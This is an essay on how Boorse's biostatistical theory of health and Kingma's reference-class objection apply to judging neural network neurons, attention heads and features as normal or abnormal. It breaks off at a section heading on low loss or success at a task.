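# Choosing the reference class for statistical normality of neural network components

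## Boorse's theory of normal function and the parts of a neural network

A testosterone level that is normal in a man generally counts as a sign of disease in a woman, because doctors compare each patient with others of the same sex. Kingma (2007) uses this example in *What is it to be healthy?* to show why a theory that equates health with typical functioning cannot use the whole human species as its standard. Philosophers of medicine call the comparison group the reference class.

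The same question arises for the parts of a neural network, the kind of program that underlies current language models. These networks contain many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every piece of text the network processes. We have to choose a comparison before we can call a neuron abnormal. Suppose, for example, that a neuron produces a large number on 3% of sentences. That rate may be high for English prose but ordinary for computer code. It may also be steady over the life of this network but far above the rate of the matching neuron in other networks that the same engineers trained in the same way.

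The theory of health that depends most openly on such comparisons is the biostatistical theory of the philosopher Christopher Boorse. He built it for organisms, so applying it to networks is an extrapolation. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse wanted an account that would let a biologist identify diseases without first deciding what is good or bad for people. He applied statistics to biological functions alone, and defined a healthy organism as one whose parts do their typical work at least as well as is typical. He rejected defining disease as an undesirable condition, because being short can spoil a life more than a minor allergy does, and only the allergy is a disease. He also rejected defining it as a rare condition, because red hair is unusual but healthy.

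### The four clauses

In paraphrase, the definition runs as follows.

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, which Boorse specifies as one age group of one sex of one species.
2. The normal function of a part or process is the contribution that it typically makes, among members of that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy if each of its internal parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
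4. A disease is a type of internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

The wording has barely changed since. Altinok (2024), in *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual*, quotes Boorse's 2014 restatement, which keeps all four clauses, with a note that "pathological condition" later replaces "disease". The broader term helps because the theory covers broken bones and gunshot wounds as well as infections.

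In the second clause, "function" means a contribution to a goal. In the sense Boorse borrows from earlier philosophers of biology, an organism has a goal if it tends to adjust its behaviour to changes around it in ways that bring about the same result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds, the compounds help muscles contract, the muscles let a spider spin its web, and the web helps the spider live and breed. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make heart sounds. Boorse admits that biology alone does not determine the top goals, since an ecologist and a geneticist may care about different ones. He follows physiologists in choosing individual survival and reproduction. Once someone has picked the goals, whether a part contributes to them is a matter of fact. A network neither survives nor reproduces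 in this sense, so applying the theory to networks requires another goal, and the obvious candidate is success at the task on which engineers trained the network.

The word "typically" also matters, because it makes a statement about function a claim about a population. If a squirrel caught its tail in a crack and so escaped a passing car, protection from cars would not become a function of squirrels' tails. Likewise, the lens of the eye has the function of focusing light even though some people have cataracts.

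*Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the reference class in Boorse's theory. The class determines what a part's functions are, and it sets the level of performance for judging an individual's part. Boorse's own examples illustrate both uses. For the first, haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots in a wound, but the inability to regrow an arm is not, because human limbs do not typically grow back. In a species that regenerates its limbs, that inability would be a disease. Similarly, a healthy person must make insulin but need not make vitamin C. Night blindness illustrates the second use. Humans and cats both see in dim light, but a person with ordinary human night vision is healthy even though any cat sees better. Changing the reference class can therefore turn a healthy part into a diseased one, or the reverse, without any change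 in the part itself.

The third clause requires readiness because many parts perform their functions only on certain occasions. Eyes work when they are open, and blood clots after an injury. A haemophiliac who never gets cut still has a disease, because their blood is not ready to clot normally. Boorse adds that the appropriate occasions are an empirical fact about the reference class, so the class also determines when a part should act.

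### Variants of one design and separate designs

A physiologist describes what is typical of a species with a composite portrait, which Boorse calls the species design. Each detail of the textbook frog, for example, is statistically normal, though perhaps no real frog matches it in every respect. Such a portrait is difficult to construct when healthy members of a species differ from one another.

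For some differences, Boorse keeps a single design that lists the alternatives, joined by "or". Human blood, for example, is typically A or B or AB or O, and human irises are typically blue or brown or green. He calls this a disjunctive treatment. No version of such a trait is required for health, and a version is a disease only if it depresses some function far below the group's mean.

Boorse does not think that sex can go into the portrait as a list of alternatives. It would be true to write that humans have either ovaries or testicles, and either wombs or penises, but this would permit any mixture. It would leave out the fact that the female characters occur together and make up one coherent working design, as the male characters do. He also separates classes by age, for the somewhat different reason that the functions themselves change over a life. An infant's skeleton grows and an adult's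 does not, while adults produce sperm or ovulate and infants do neither. The change is clearest in insects, where the caterpillar, the pupa and the butterfly have hardly any way of life in common.

The test is roughly whether differences occur together as a system or vary independently, which is a matter of degree, and Boorse does not say how much clustering a separate class requires. His remarks on race show how loose this test is. After naming male newborns and girls of seven to nine as examples of the classes that medicine uses, he adds that in other contexts, perhaps even in medicine, one would have to factor in race. His formal definition leaves race out, but some accounts of the theory include it. Kingma describes the class as an age group of a sex of a race of a species, and *Defining mental disorder* lists race, age and gender. Boorse's recent statements name only species, sex and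 age. Kingma's main objection is that no empirical fact makes even these the right classes.

### The lower limit of normal

For Boorse, a part functions abnormally when its efficiency falls more than a certain distance below the mean of the reference class. That distance is a matter of convention, as any statistical cutoff on a continuous distribution must be. He thinks the choice seldom matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. He sets no upper limit, so a long-distance runner's heart can be far above average without being diseased.

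A conventional cutoff for pathology can be set in more than one way. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, considers a reading that calls some small percentage at the bottom of the class pathological. The share of unhealthy parts would then stay the same however well or badly the class as a whole was doing, which cannot be right for hip fractures or heart failure. Hausman prefers to use statistics only to find the median level, which counts as adequate functioning, and to call a part pathological if it works significantly worse than that. How much worse remains open. Hausman also points out that efficiency need not follow a bell curve and that some parts may simply be on or off, so the choice between mean and median can matter. If nine parts in ten work fully and the tenth does not work at all, the median is full efficiency and the mean is 90 percent, a level at which none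 of the ten works.

A part's efficiency is different from the amount it produces. Too much thyroid hormone is as much a disease as too little, but this is consistent with the rule that only low efficiency counts as pathological. Boorse takes the thyroid's function to be secreting the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs, so an overactive gland is an inefficient one. Hausman gives the statistically normal levels of the two main thyroid hormones as 0.8 to 1.8 and 46 to 120 micrograms per litre of blood serum, and notes that departures on either side bring goitre and muscle weakness. To judge the gland's efficiency from these levels, a physiologist has to know how they affect the rest of the body. The physiologist also has to know how the gland responds to the pituitary hormone that controls it, because a healthy thyroid will produce too much if the pituitary overstimulates it.

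Laboratory "normal ranges" have the same problem. *The Meaning of Clinical Normality* (Boorse, 2022) argues that such a range entails nothing about disease. The range conventionally covers the central 95 percent of an apparently healthy group, so about one healthy person in twenty falls outside it by construction, and the quantity measured may have only a remote connection with any function. A neuron's output is a quantity of this kind. A neuron with unusual outputs is statistically odd, but only some measure of its contribution can show whether it works badly.

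### Conditions that nearly every member of the class has

A standard based on what is typical has difficulty with diseases that almost everyone has. Boorse discusses tooth decay, lung irritation, hardening of the arteries and enlarged prostates in old men. Part of his answer is to compare each location in the body with the same location in other people. Most people may have some tooth decay, but if no single spot is decayed in most mouths, decay at any given spot is still below the norm for that spot. This answer fails for damage that spreads evenly, such as the effect of polluted air on the lungs. For such cases he proposes a separate clause that counts a limitation on functional ability as a disease if environmental agents cause it, however common it is. He describes this clause as more speculative than the other four. The clause implies that no genetic disease can be universal, because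 a defect that every member of the reference class inherits is part of the design.

Boorse's position on these cases has changed somewhat. According to Rakhra (2019), in *The dental anomaly*, he later declined to split the definition in two for so few examples and accepted that tooth decay is normal. Rakhra finds this hard to believe, partly because only about a third of British adults had obvious decay in the most recent national survey. By that count the condition is not universal, and the definition's ordinary clauses might cover it. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) cites the usage of pathology textbooks to treat atherosclerosis of the coronary arteries as a disease from its earliest stage, while granting that perhaps nearly all adults have it. The argument from location could make the theory agree with that usage if the fatty deposits form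 in different places in different people.

Old age is the harder case. Because age helps to define the reference class, a decline that is typical of seventy-year-olds is normal in a person of seventy, but doctors sometimes count such a decline as disease. They diagnose osteoporosis in women over 50 whose bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for young women. Osteoporosis and a milder category that begins at one standard deviation below the mean together cover 56 percent of women over 50, according to Boorse (2023), in *Boundaries of Disease*. Boorse says the theory could be revised to count every functional decline after maturity as pathological, which would make osteoporosis an ordinary disease. Young adults would then in effect be the standard for older people. Networks can present a similar problem, since a weakness found in every network of the same design will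 not show up in a comparison among those networks.

### The parts of a network and how they come about

A neural network is a long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A neuron is one small step in it. The neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

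Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and f is often a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. The output a is the neuron's activation on a given input. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.1, and a constant of −0.2, the sum is 0.1 and the neuron outputs 0.1. If the second input rises to 4, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron outputs 0.

Language models also contain attention heads. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. At each token, an attention head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. One head may draw mostly on the previous token, and another may connect a pronoun with an earlier name. A head outputs a list of numbers, so comparing heads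 statistically requires summarizing each one with a single figure, such as the share of attention that falls on the previous token. Researchers also study learned features, which are patterns of activation spread over many neurons and which may track, say, whether a text is in French. Here, "component" means a neuron, a head or a feature.

These components acquire their tasks indirectly, through training, rather than from an engineer. The weights start out random. The network makes predictions about example data, usually the next token in a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong they were. An automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats a very large number of times. The architecture (the layout of the calculation), the data, the objective and the settings together make up the training recipe. A separate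 number, the seed, fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs of one recipe with different seeds can produce networks that predict about equally well but differ inside, so a neuron in one may have no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other.

Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Fine-tuning means resuming training from a finished checkpoint with new data, for instance to make a general language model better at answering medical questions. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent checkpoint are siblings.

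Ablation is the usual way to find out what a component contributes. The experimenter removes the component, or replaces its output with zero or its average value, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If the loss is 3.20 with a neuron in place and 3.25 without it, the neuron's contribution on that test is 0.05. This figure is closer than an activation to what Boorse means by functional efficiency, because it measures a contribution to a goal.

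Ablation is still an imperfect test of function in Boorse's sense. A neuron that matters only for Hebrew text will seem useless in a test on English, much as blood's ability to clot makes no difference to a person without a wound. Reserve capacity can also mislead an experimenter. Boorse observes that measurable kidney function can stay normal in chronic kidney disease until about half of the organ's filtering units are gone. He still counts the kidney as diseased, because he judges the parts and not the output of the whole. Similarly, if other components of a network can make up for a missing one, ablating it will not change the loss, and the experimenter will need a more local measurement to learn what the component was doing.

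## Kingma's objection that the choice of class is arbitrary, and the replies

Applying Boorse's definition to anyone requires first choosing a reference class. He chooses age groups of one sex of one species, and Kingma asks what makes those classes the right ones. Her 2007 argument, paraphrased, has five premises and a conclusion.

1. On Boorse's theory, whether a part is healthy depends on the class with which we compare it.
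2. Some classes produce verdicts that no doctor would accept, so the theory needs a rule that admits some classes and excludes others.
3. The rule cannot mention health or disease, because those are the terms that the theory has to explain.
4. The rule has to rest on empirical facts, because Boorse claims that such facts alone separate the healthy from the sick.
5. Boorse's own rule, which asks for a natural class of uniform functional design, does not exclude the unwanted classes.
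6. So no empirical fact settles where health ends and disease begins, and the choice of class is a value judgment.

Kingma's example of an unwanted reference class is unusually heavy drinkers. Damaged livers are typical of this group, so they would count as normal if we compared heavy drinkers only with one another. The same reasoning applies to other conditions. Short-sighted eyes, for example, would count as normal if we compared short-sighted people only with one another.

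Boorse cannot rule out heavy drinkers as a reference class on the grounds that their livers are diseased, because we would already need a reference class to know who is ill. He also cannot just list species, sex and age, because someone else could write a longer list, and he would need some fact to show that the longer list was wrong.

### The words "natural", "uniform" and "design"

"Natural" has several meanings, and Kingma finds none that helps. If it means occurring in nature, it excludes nobody, because people with diabetes occur in nature too. If it means common, it wrongly excludes queen bees, which are very rare but surely have a design of their own, and wrongly includes short-sighted people, who are very common. It might also mean belonging to a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, such as a chemical element. Boorse would then have to show that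 men are a natural kind and that people with Down's syndrome are not, though in both cases a genetic structure produces a set of recognizable characteristics. If both groups are natural kinds, he would need another reason to use one and not the other, which was the original question.

Uniformity fails to single out Boorse's classes for a simpler reason. Their members resemble one another, as any atlas of anatomy shows, but an atlas of pathology shows that cases of the same disease do too, and doctors rely on those resemblances to make diagnoses.

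"Design" is harder to dismiss. Male and female seem to be versions of the human body in a way that pneumonia does not. Kingma looks for a fact that would support this impression. Innateness does not distinguish designs from diseases, because some diseases are innate, whereas people acquire their age and some animals acquire their sex. Genes do not distinguish them either, because Huntington's disease is as genetic as maleness. The remaining option is evolution, since a design could be a variant that natural selection maintains. However, Boorse has explicitly denied that evolution matters to physiological function, and selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia, which is a disease. Kingma does not examine this option in detail, so her case is least complete here. "Design" may also transfer best to neural networks, because their makers deliberately choose a training recipe.

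Another complaint is that Boorse's phrase states a single requirement, which Kingma splits into parts. *On the Limits of Kingma's Critique of Boorse's Bio-Statistical Theory* argues that her argument about uniformity commits a decomposition fallacy, roughly an illegitimate step from a whole to its parts. Reading the phrase as a whole does not seem to help Boorse much, though. Werkhoven (2020) defends him in *Health and Reference Classes*, but summarizes Kingma's point as the claim that Down's syndrome is as natural, as uniform and as genetically "designed" as being male, which covers all three words at once.

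### A rival theory with one more class

Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones that belong to the concept of health, and that other classes would give other concepts, which medicine might have used but does not. Boorse had said something similar about his choice of goals, arguing that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgment but does not make "wood" an evaluative word.

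Kingma accepts the reply and then shows the problem it creates for Boorse. She describes a theory, XST, that is the same as Boorse's biostatistical theory (BST) except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. On the BST, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with reproductive function that is typical of a person's age and sex. Boorse accepts this conclusion, though he denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. On XST, homosexuality is normal because the theory compares homosexual people with one another.

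Whether homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's account depends on whether the BST or the XST is correct, which depends in turn on whether sexual orientation is a proper reference class. If no fact settles that, no fact settles whether homosexuality is a disease. To prefer the BST, one must already have decided that homosexuality is not a normal variation in the way that sex is, so using the theory to classify homosexuality as a disease assumes that judgment rather than supporting it.

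XST is a device for isolating one disputed condition on which two otherwise identical theories give different verdicts, so that nothing else can favour either theory. It is not a serious proposal about medicine. It leaves Boorse with what Kingma calls a more modest claim, that his theory gives value-free verdicts once someone has fixed the classes.

### Boorse's appeal to medical usage

Boorse answered in 2014 with an analogy, which Werkhoven reports. Suppose one theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. They disagree about whether an adult female pig is a mare. We can settle this by looking at how people use the word, without making a value judgment about pigs. Boorse thinks we can choose between the BST and XST in the same way, by looking at how medical professionals use "disease". He means to describe a concept that medicine already has, and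 he writes, in a passage that Binney quotes, that the alternatives "exist only in the minds of philosophers".

Werkhoven finds the analogy weak in two respects. "Female" means the same thing for horses as for all mammals, but what counts as "statistically normal" changes with the reference class. It is also true by definition that a mare is a horse, whereas knowing what the words mean isn't enough to tell whether short-sightedness is a disease. Boorse could give up the point about definitions and rely on a survey of what doctors say. Werkhoven doubts that this would persuade Kingma's side, because the survey might only record what the medical profession values. If doctors had valued other things, some version of XST might have fitted their usage better.

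This is a practical worry, as Kingma's example of homosexuality shows. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its manual of disorders in 1973. No fact about reproduction changed that year, so its classification under the BST did not change either. In this one case, current usage fits XST better than the BST, even though Boorse derives the BST from usage.

The analogy still shows that people can choose between two definitions without approving or disapproving of the things defined. The existence of a rival to the BST therefore does not prove that the choice between the two depends on values.

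### Justifying a definition and stating it

A definition is circular if understanding it requires already understanding the term it defines. Werkhoven points out that Boorse's definition of disease is not circular in this sense. We could explain "statistically normal", "function" and "reference class" to someone who had never heard of disease. We need prior knowledge of disease only to argue that the definition is a good one. Philosophers test theories of causation on clear examples of cause and effect, and nobody objects that these tests presuppose causes. Boorse may likewise defend his reference classes on the ground that they correctly classify pneumonia as a disease.

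This refutes the charge that the definition itself is circular, but it helps Boorse less with disputed conditions. A theory fitted to clear cases can settle an unclear one only if the clear cases allow just one way to extend the theory. XST agrees with the BST about pneumonia and every other condition except homosexuality, so the clear cases allow at least two.

Werkhoven acknowledges this difficulty. He notes that the BST is simpler than the XST because it uses one fewer factor, but he grants that this small advantage is not decisive. His main answer is that a condition cannot define the reference class if the question is whether that condition is healthy. Asking whether short-sightedness is pathological means comparing short-sighted eyes with other eyes, which is impossible within a class made up entirely of short-sighted people. Species and sex can define reference classes because nobody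 sensibly asks whether it is unhealthy to be a parrot or a hen.

Werkhoven's rule depends on which questions seem sensible, which makes age a difficult case. He admits that it makes some sense to ask whether being a certain age is unhealthy, though he thinks people do not typically ask this about, say, their early forties. But they do ask it about old age. In 2014 Boorse called it "a live scientific issue" whether old age is a genetically controlled stage of human life, and said that some might therefore treat the health of normal aging as an empirical question. If that question is open, Werkhoven's rule forbids a separate class for the old, and Boorse's theory can no longer make full use of age, one of its three factors.

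Werkhoven also denies that people first sort conditions by whether they dislike them and then adjust the classes to match. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save a person's life in a smallpox epidemic. Sterility is pathological even in someone who has a large family and no contraception and is glad to be sterile. He adds that even if dislike did guide the first sorting, the disliked conditions might still share some factual feature, and a definition could then refer to that feature alone. The examples are good evidence that "disease" does not mean "condition that people dislike". But Kingma's argument requires only that the facts do not determine which class to use, and the examples do not address that claim.

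Kingma also criticises Boorse's choice of survival and reproduction as the goals of an organism. Hershenov (2020), in *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, argues that naturalists, who think that facts alone determine what is a disease, can defend both the goals and the classes without circularity and without arbitrary or value-driven judgments. To succeed, this defence needs a factual rule that gives the right classes.

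### Survival as a test for classes

Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposes a factual rule. Under it, a class qualifies only if it is natural and the feature its members share does not lower their prospects of survival or reproduction, judged by what is typical of the whole species. To apply the rule, we ask whether a member would have better prospects without the feature. Heavy drinkers and people with diabetes or Down's syndrome would, so none of these groups can be a reference class. The naturalness requirement excludes groups such as prisoners in the Gulag, whose poor prospects come from human institutions rather than their bodies.

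Old people seem to fail the test, because they die sooner than the young. Wiśniewski replies that age itself does not cause disease. A person of fifty can be healthier than a person of thirty, and the weakness that usually comes with age is not caused by the mere passage of time.

Kingma (2012), in a reply also called *A note on being healthy*, first objects that Wiśniewski's account would rule out men as a reference class. In nearly all societies men die at higher rates than women at every age, so being male lowers a person's prospects. If Wiśniewski ignored small reductions, people with common colds would qualify as a class, since a cold hardly shortens anyone's life, and their colds would be normal.

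Her objection about age is more fundamental. Wiśniewski accepts the old as a reference class because the feature that defines it, the number of years lived, is not what weakens its members. Kingma answers that almost any group of sick people can be defined by a harmless feature in the same way. Diabetics often have glucose in their urine, but the harm comes from the underlying diabetes, so "people with glucose in their urine" passes the test even though "people with diabetes" fails. Similarly, people with Down's syndrome can be included as people with a certain fold of the eyelid. Excluding features because they are signs of a disease would make the account circular again.

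The alternative is to ignore causes and look only at how well each group survives and reproduces. Newborn babies fail this test, because their death rate is high and they cannot reproduce. A determined naturalist might accept that old age is a disease, but would hardly accept that infancy is. As Kingma says, Boorse introduced reference classes because some healthy groups have worse prospects than others. A test based on prospects is therefore likely to exclude some of the groups he meant to protect.

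### Osteoporosis and the T-score

Boorse's appeal to usage is an empirical claim about what doctors do, and Binney tests it on osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones. Doctors diagnose it with an X-ray scan that measures the mineral in a bone per square centimetre. When this scan appeared in the 1980s, it gave doctors a number but no agreed standard by which to judge it. In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) published one, the T-score:

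T = (x − m) / s

Here x is the patient's bone density, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation for young women. A T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis. If young women have a mean of 0.85 grams per square centimetre and a standard deviation of 0.12, a 75-year-old woman with a density of 0.54 has a T-score of −2.6, so she has the disease. But if women her own age have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.11, she is only one standard deviation below their mean, which is ordinary for her age.

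Boorse's theory, as he usually states it, requires comparing her with her peers. Some doctors also favour this comparison, because they worry that the T-score labels too many people as ill. Others reject it because it would hide the considerable danger an old woman may be in even if her bones are typical for her age. About one woman in three over fifty will break a bone after a minor knock or fall, and the risk rises with age.

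Boorse has considered revising his theory to use young adults as the standard for everyone older. This would bring it into line with the T-score, but he notes that it would also make menopause pathological, which the medical profession does not seem ready to accept.

That revision cannot explain how doctors diagnose men. Since 2007 the WHO has compared men over fifty, as well as older women, with white American women aged 20 to 29. No account of human life stages makes that group the natural class for an old man. Binney traces the choice to the risk of fracture. Men have bigger bones, which get higher readings on the scan, so young men score higher on average than young women. But a man and a woman with the same reading have about the same risk. If doctors compared men with young men, a man would be diagnosed at a lower risk than a woman would. Many specialists thought it unreasonable to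 diagnose only one of two people with the same risk, although the decision remains controversial among them.

The WHO also considered defining osteoporosis by reference to people who had already broken bones. Doctors would find the average bone density of these people and draw a line two standard deviations above it, and anyone below the line would have osteoporosis. This reverses Boorse's method, in which we learn what is diseased from what is typical. The WHO did not adopt this standard because the densities of people who break bones and people who do not overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. Binney finds no sign that anyone thought sick people were the wrong reference class in principle. The WHO chose a cutoff of −2.5 partly because it picked out about 30 percent of women past menopause, which roughly matched their lifetime risk of a fracture.

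Doctors report a patient's distance from the mean of a sample of young women, rather than simply the risk, largely because scanners from different manufacturers give different readings for the same patient. If each machine has its own sample, these distances are comparable across machines even though the raw readings are not. The reference class is therefore partly a way to calibrate the scanners, which has nothing to do with natural designs.

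Boorse could reply that doctors use a cutoff of this kind to decide whom to treat, not who is diseased. In *Boundaries of Disease*, he says this about high blood pressure and high cholesterol, whose official cutoffs depend partly on whether good treatment is available and what it costs. But he allows that osteoporosis may be an exception. Its definition rests on a statistical distribution, the danger is immediate, and a broken bone is a failure of one of the skeleton's main functions.

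His distinction works better against Binney's evidence from FRAX, a tool that combines bone density with age, smoking, earlier fractures and other factors to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of fracture. British guidelines used to recommend treatment for anyone whose risk matched that of a woman of the same age who had already had a fracture. The threshold was therefore 7 percent at fifty and 34 percent at ninety, though the guidelines now keep it constant from seventy onwards. An American organization recommends treatment at 20 percent whatever the patient's age. Women who have had a fracture run a higher risk in Britain than in Spain, so the British method would set a lower threshold in Spain. Binney concludes that the same risk can be a disease in one country and not in another. That conclusion depends on equating high risk with disease, as some doctors do, but the British guidelines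 distinguish the threshold for treatment from the diagnosis. The WHO's use of young women's bones to diagnose old men is better evidence against Boorse, because the WHO is defining the disease.

### Finer classes within one species, sex and age

Doctors compare children's bone density with that of others of the same age and sex, which at first makes low bone density look like a better case for Boorse. But Binney (2024) shows in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* that doctors also adjust for stage of puberty, skeletal maturity, body size and muscle mass. According to Binney, they calibrate these adjustments by what they already know about health and disease, and they also have practical aims such as predicting fractures.

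Adjusting for muscle mass requires prior knowledge, because the doctor first has to judge whether a child's lack of muscle is healthy. If an illness has weakened the child's muscles and bones together, the bones may look normal when compared with those of children who have equally little muscle, and the illness may go unnoticed. If the child is small-muscled but well, the same comparison may prevent a false alarm.

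Werkhoven's distinction defends this practice less well than it defended Boorse's definition. A philosopher may use clear cases of disease to justify a theory and then apply the theory without looking back at them, whereas these doctors use what they know about disease to choose the class and then use the class to make a diagnosis. This need not be a vicious circle, since they may know about muscle disease from other evidence. But it is hard to describe it as finding the child's natural class.

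Even within a class of the same species, sex and age, a modest subdivision can change who gets a low score. *Impact of outer width of the metacarpal diaphysis* used hand X-rays of eight-year-old girls and boys to find the third with the least bone mass. When it compared each child with the average for all the children of that sex, most of those with low bone mass had narrow bones, and few had wide ones. When it compared children only with others whose bones were similarly wide, the low scores were spread more evenly across bone widths, and some belonged to different children.

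Species, sex and age also leave open when the members of the class lived. Boorse favours a long stretch of the species' history because, he argues, its design changes only over evolutionary time. He cites estimates that systolic blood pressure at sixty averages 145 in present-day Western societies and was about 110 in prehistoric ones, and that fewer than 1 percent of Westerners are below the prehistoric figure. A reading of 145 at sixty is therefore ordinary today but would have been very high in prehistory. Boorse accepts the conclusion that nearly everyone in a modern society has some dysfunction. A doctor who compares patients with living people would not, and the three factors do not determine which of them is right.

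### Which premises survive

Boorse and his defenders do not deny that verdicts depend on the reference class, or that the theory has to exclude some classes. Kingma's claim that "natural", "uniform" and "design" do not exclude them also stands, though it is unclear whether an evolutionary account of design could. The charge of circularity is only partly right. Boorse's definition is not circular, but it cannot settle a dispute about a condition if we must first settle that dispute to know whether the condition defines a class.

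The weakest step in Kingma's argument is the move from "no fact decides which reference class to use" to "values decide it". Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, distinguishes values that help to make something a disease from values that lead people to choose one definition over another. Physicists study elementary particles because people value knowledge of the basic structure of the universe, but the particles do not depend on anyone's values. Thorell accepts that values influence how people choose to define dysfunction, and doubts that nature contains a uniquely correct set of reference classes. But the facts that a definition picks out exist whether or not anyone cares about them. In an illustration Thorell borrows, the owner of 20,000 books can sort them by author, subject, size or colour. None of these is the true order, though each book has an author and a size.

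Binney's cases fit this account better than they fit either Boorse's or Kingma's original position. Doctors chose young women as the standard for old men because they wanted to predict fractures and because they thought equal risk deserved an equal diagnosis. Binney calls the second reason an ethical intuition, so values did influence the choice. Those values concerned the purpose of the diagnosis, not whether thin bones are undesirable or what a normal old man should be like.

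Boorse can keep the modest claim that Kingma offered him, that the verdicts are factual once someone has fixed the class. Werkhoven thinks such a theory would still deserve to be called value-free. Kingma disagrees, because the choice of class settles the disputed cases, which are the ones people want a theory for. Their disagreement is partly about the label. The 75-year-old woman in the example above is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean for young women and one below the mean for her peers. Both statements are true, and a doctor who wants to know whether she is likely to break a hip has a reason to use the first.

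## What takes the place of species, sex and age for a network component

A doctor who compares a 75-year-old woman first with young women and then with women her own age changes the age group but keeps species and sex fixed. Engineers who want to know whether a network component is normal have less familiar choices. They can compare it with itself on other inputs, with its neighbours in the same layer, or with its counterparts in networks trained from other seeds, other checkpoints, sibling models and other architectures. Most of these comparisons correspond to different parts of Boorse's definition.

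The nearest precedent is *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), which uses the term "reference class" for groups of networks. Trott asks which other networks a finding about one network will hold for, rather than which components are faulty. Trott identifies a network by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and adds that one could also include the prompts.

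### Occasions, members, ages and species

Inputs correspond to the "typical occasions" in Boorse's third clause. Components, like organs, need not be active all the time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025)* accounts for this by scoring each part of a network from 0 to 1 separately for every input. A part scores zero on an input if the output would stay the same however much of the part were removed. The same part can therefore be essential for one sentence and irrelevant for the next without any change in its condition. Comparing a component with itself on other inputs shows how its activity varies, but doesn't provide other components to judge it against.

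The choice of inputs still affects the result. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on one text in a hundred and has no effect on the rest, the neuron's average contribution is 0.005 over all texts and 0.5 over the texts it affects. Garson and Piccinini, in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, define the appropriate situations for a function as the typical ones in which the part contributes to survival or fitness. By that definition, the relevant figure is 0.5.

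*Teleological Functions* retells a case from Kingma that is difficult for any theory that relies on occasions. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or has swallowed a paralysing poison. Stomachs typically stop in both situations, but only the poisoned one seems to be malfunctioning. Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, accepts Hausman's answer, which is to ask what the stomach is still able to do. The poisoned stomach could not digest even if its owner lay down. This answer has an odd result for networks. An input doesn't change a trained network's weights, so even a text that an attacker has written to silence a component does not make the component abnormal. Fine-tuning could, because it changes the weights.

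Networks trained from other seeds correspond to other members of the species. Their shared training recipe is the closest thing they have to a common design, but it does not guarantee the uniform functional design that Boorse requires. Developers design only the training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so researchers have to test whether two runs produce parts that do the same job.

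Checkpoints correspond to ages. Boorse compares a patient with other people of the same age, so the strict equivalent is a set of networks trained from other seeds for the same amount of training. Comparing a component with its own earlier checkpoint is more like reading a patient's old medical records. It can reveal a decline, but it doesn't provide a reference population.

Architectures correspond to species, so judging a component by its counterparts in another architecture is like judging human night vision by a cat's. Sibling models inherit their weights from one parent, which makes them more closely related than members of a species need to be. They are more like a family, and Boorse's reference classes do not include families. If a class were made up of relatives who share a hereditary defect, the defect would count as normal.

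Sex has no obvious equivalent. Boorse separates the sexes because their differences work together as a system, so the equivalent would be two types of network that come from one training recipe and differ in many connected ways. Trott found a much smaller difference in the smallest models of Pythia, a family of open language models. The heads that attend to the preceding token tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the random seed. A single difference like this is more like a blood group, which Boorse handles by listing the alternatives within one design.

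### Neighbours in the same layer

Researchers often compare a component with others in the same network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks? (2026)* describes removing each neuron of a trained network in turn, by setting its weights to zero, and ranking the neurons by how much accuracy the network loses. The top-ranked neurons count as critical. Trott gives each head a standard score for its attention to the preceding token, relative to the other heads in the network, and sets a threshold at three standard deviations. Heads beyond the threshold specialize in that kind of attention, and their scores don't suggest a fault.

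Such rankings show which parts are important or unusual, but they are a poor test of abnormality because they compare parts that may do different jobs. Thorell points out that a muscle that moves the thumb matters much less to survival than the heart does, but a normal thumb muscle does not function worse than a normal heart. We have to compare each with a standard for its own job. Likewise, a neuron at the bottom of its layer's ranking may be doing a minor job well.

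Comparing a component with its neighbours is convenient because it requires only one network, and some quantities are hard to compare any other way. In *Shannon observables (2025)*, for instance, the raw size of a neuron's weights is comparable only within a layer, because it depends on how many neurons the adjacent layers contain.

Comparing a head with its neighbours in the same layer is reasonable if they share a job, much as a doctor compares a rash with the skin around it. As Trott notes, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, and some may still share a job afterwards. But someone first has to establish that they do, and the reference class is then the heads with that job, whichever layer they are in.

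### Low loss or success at a task

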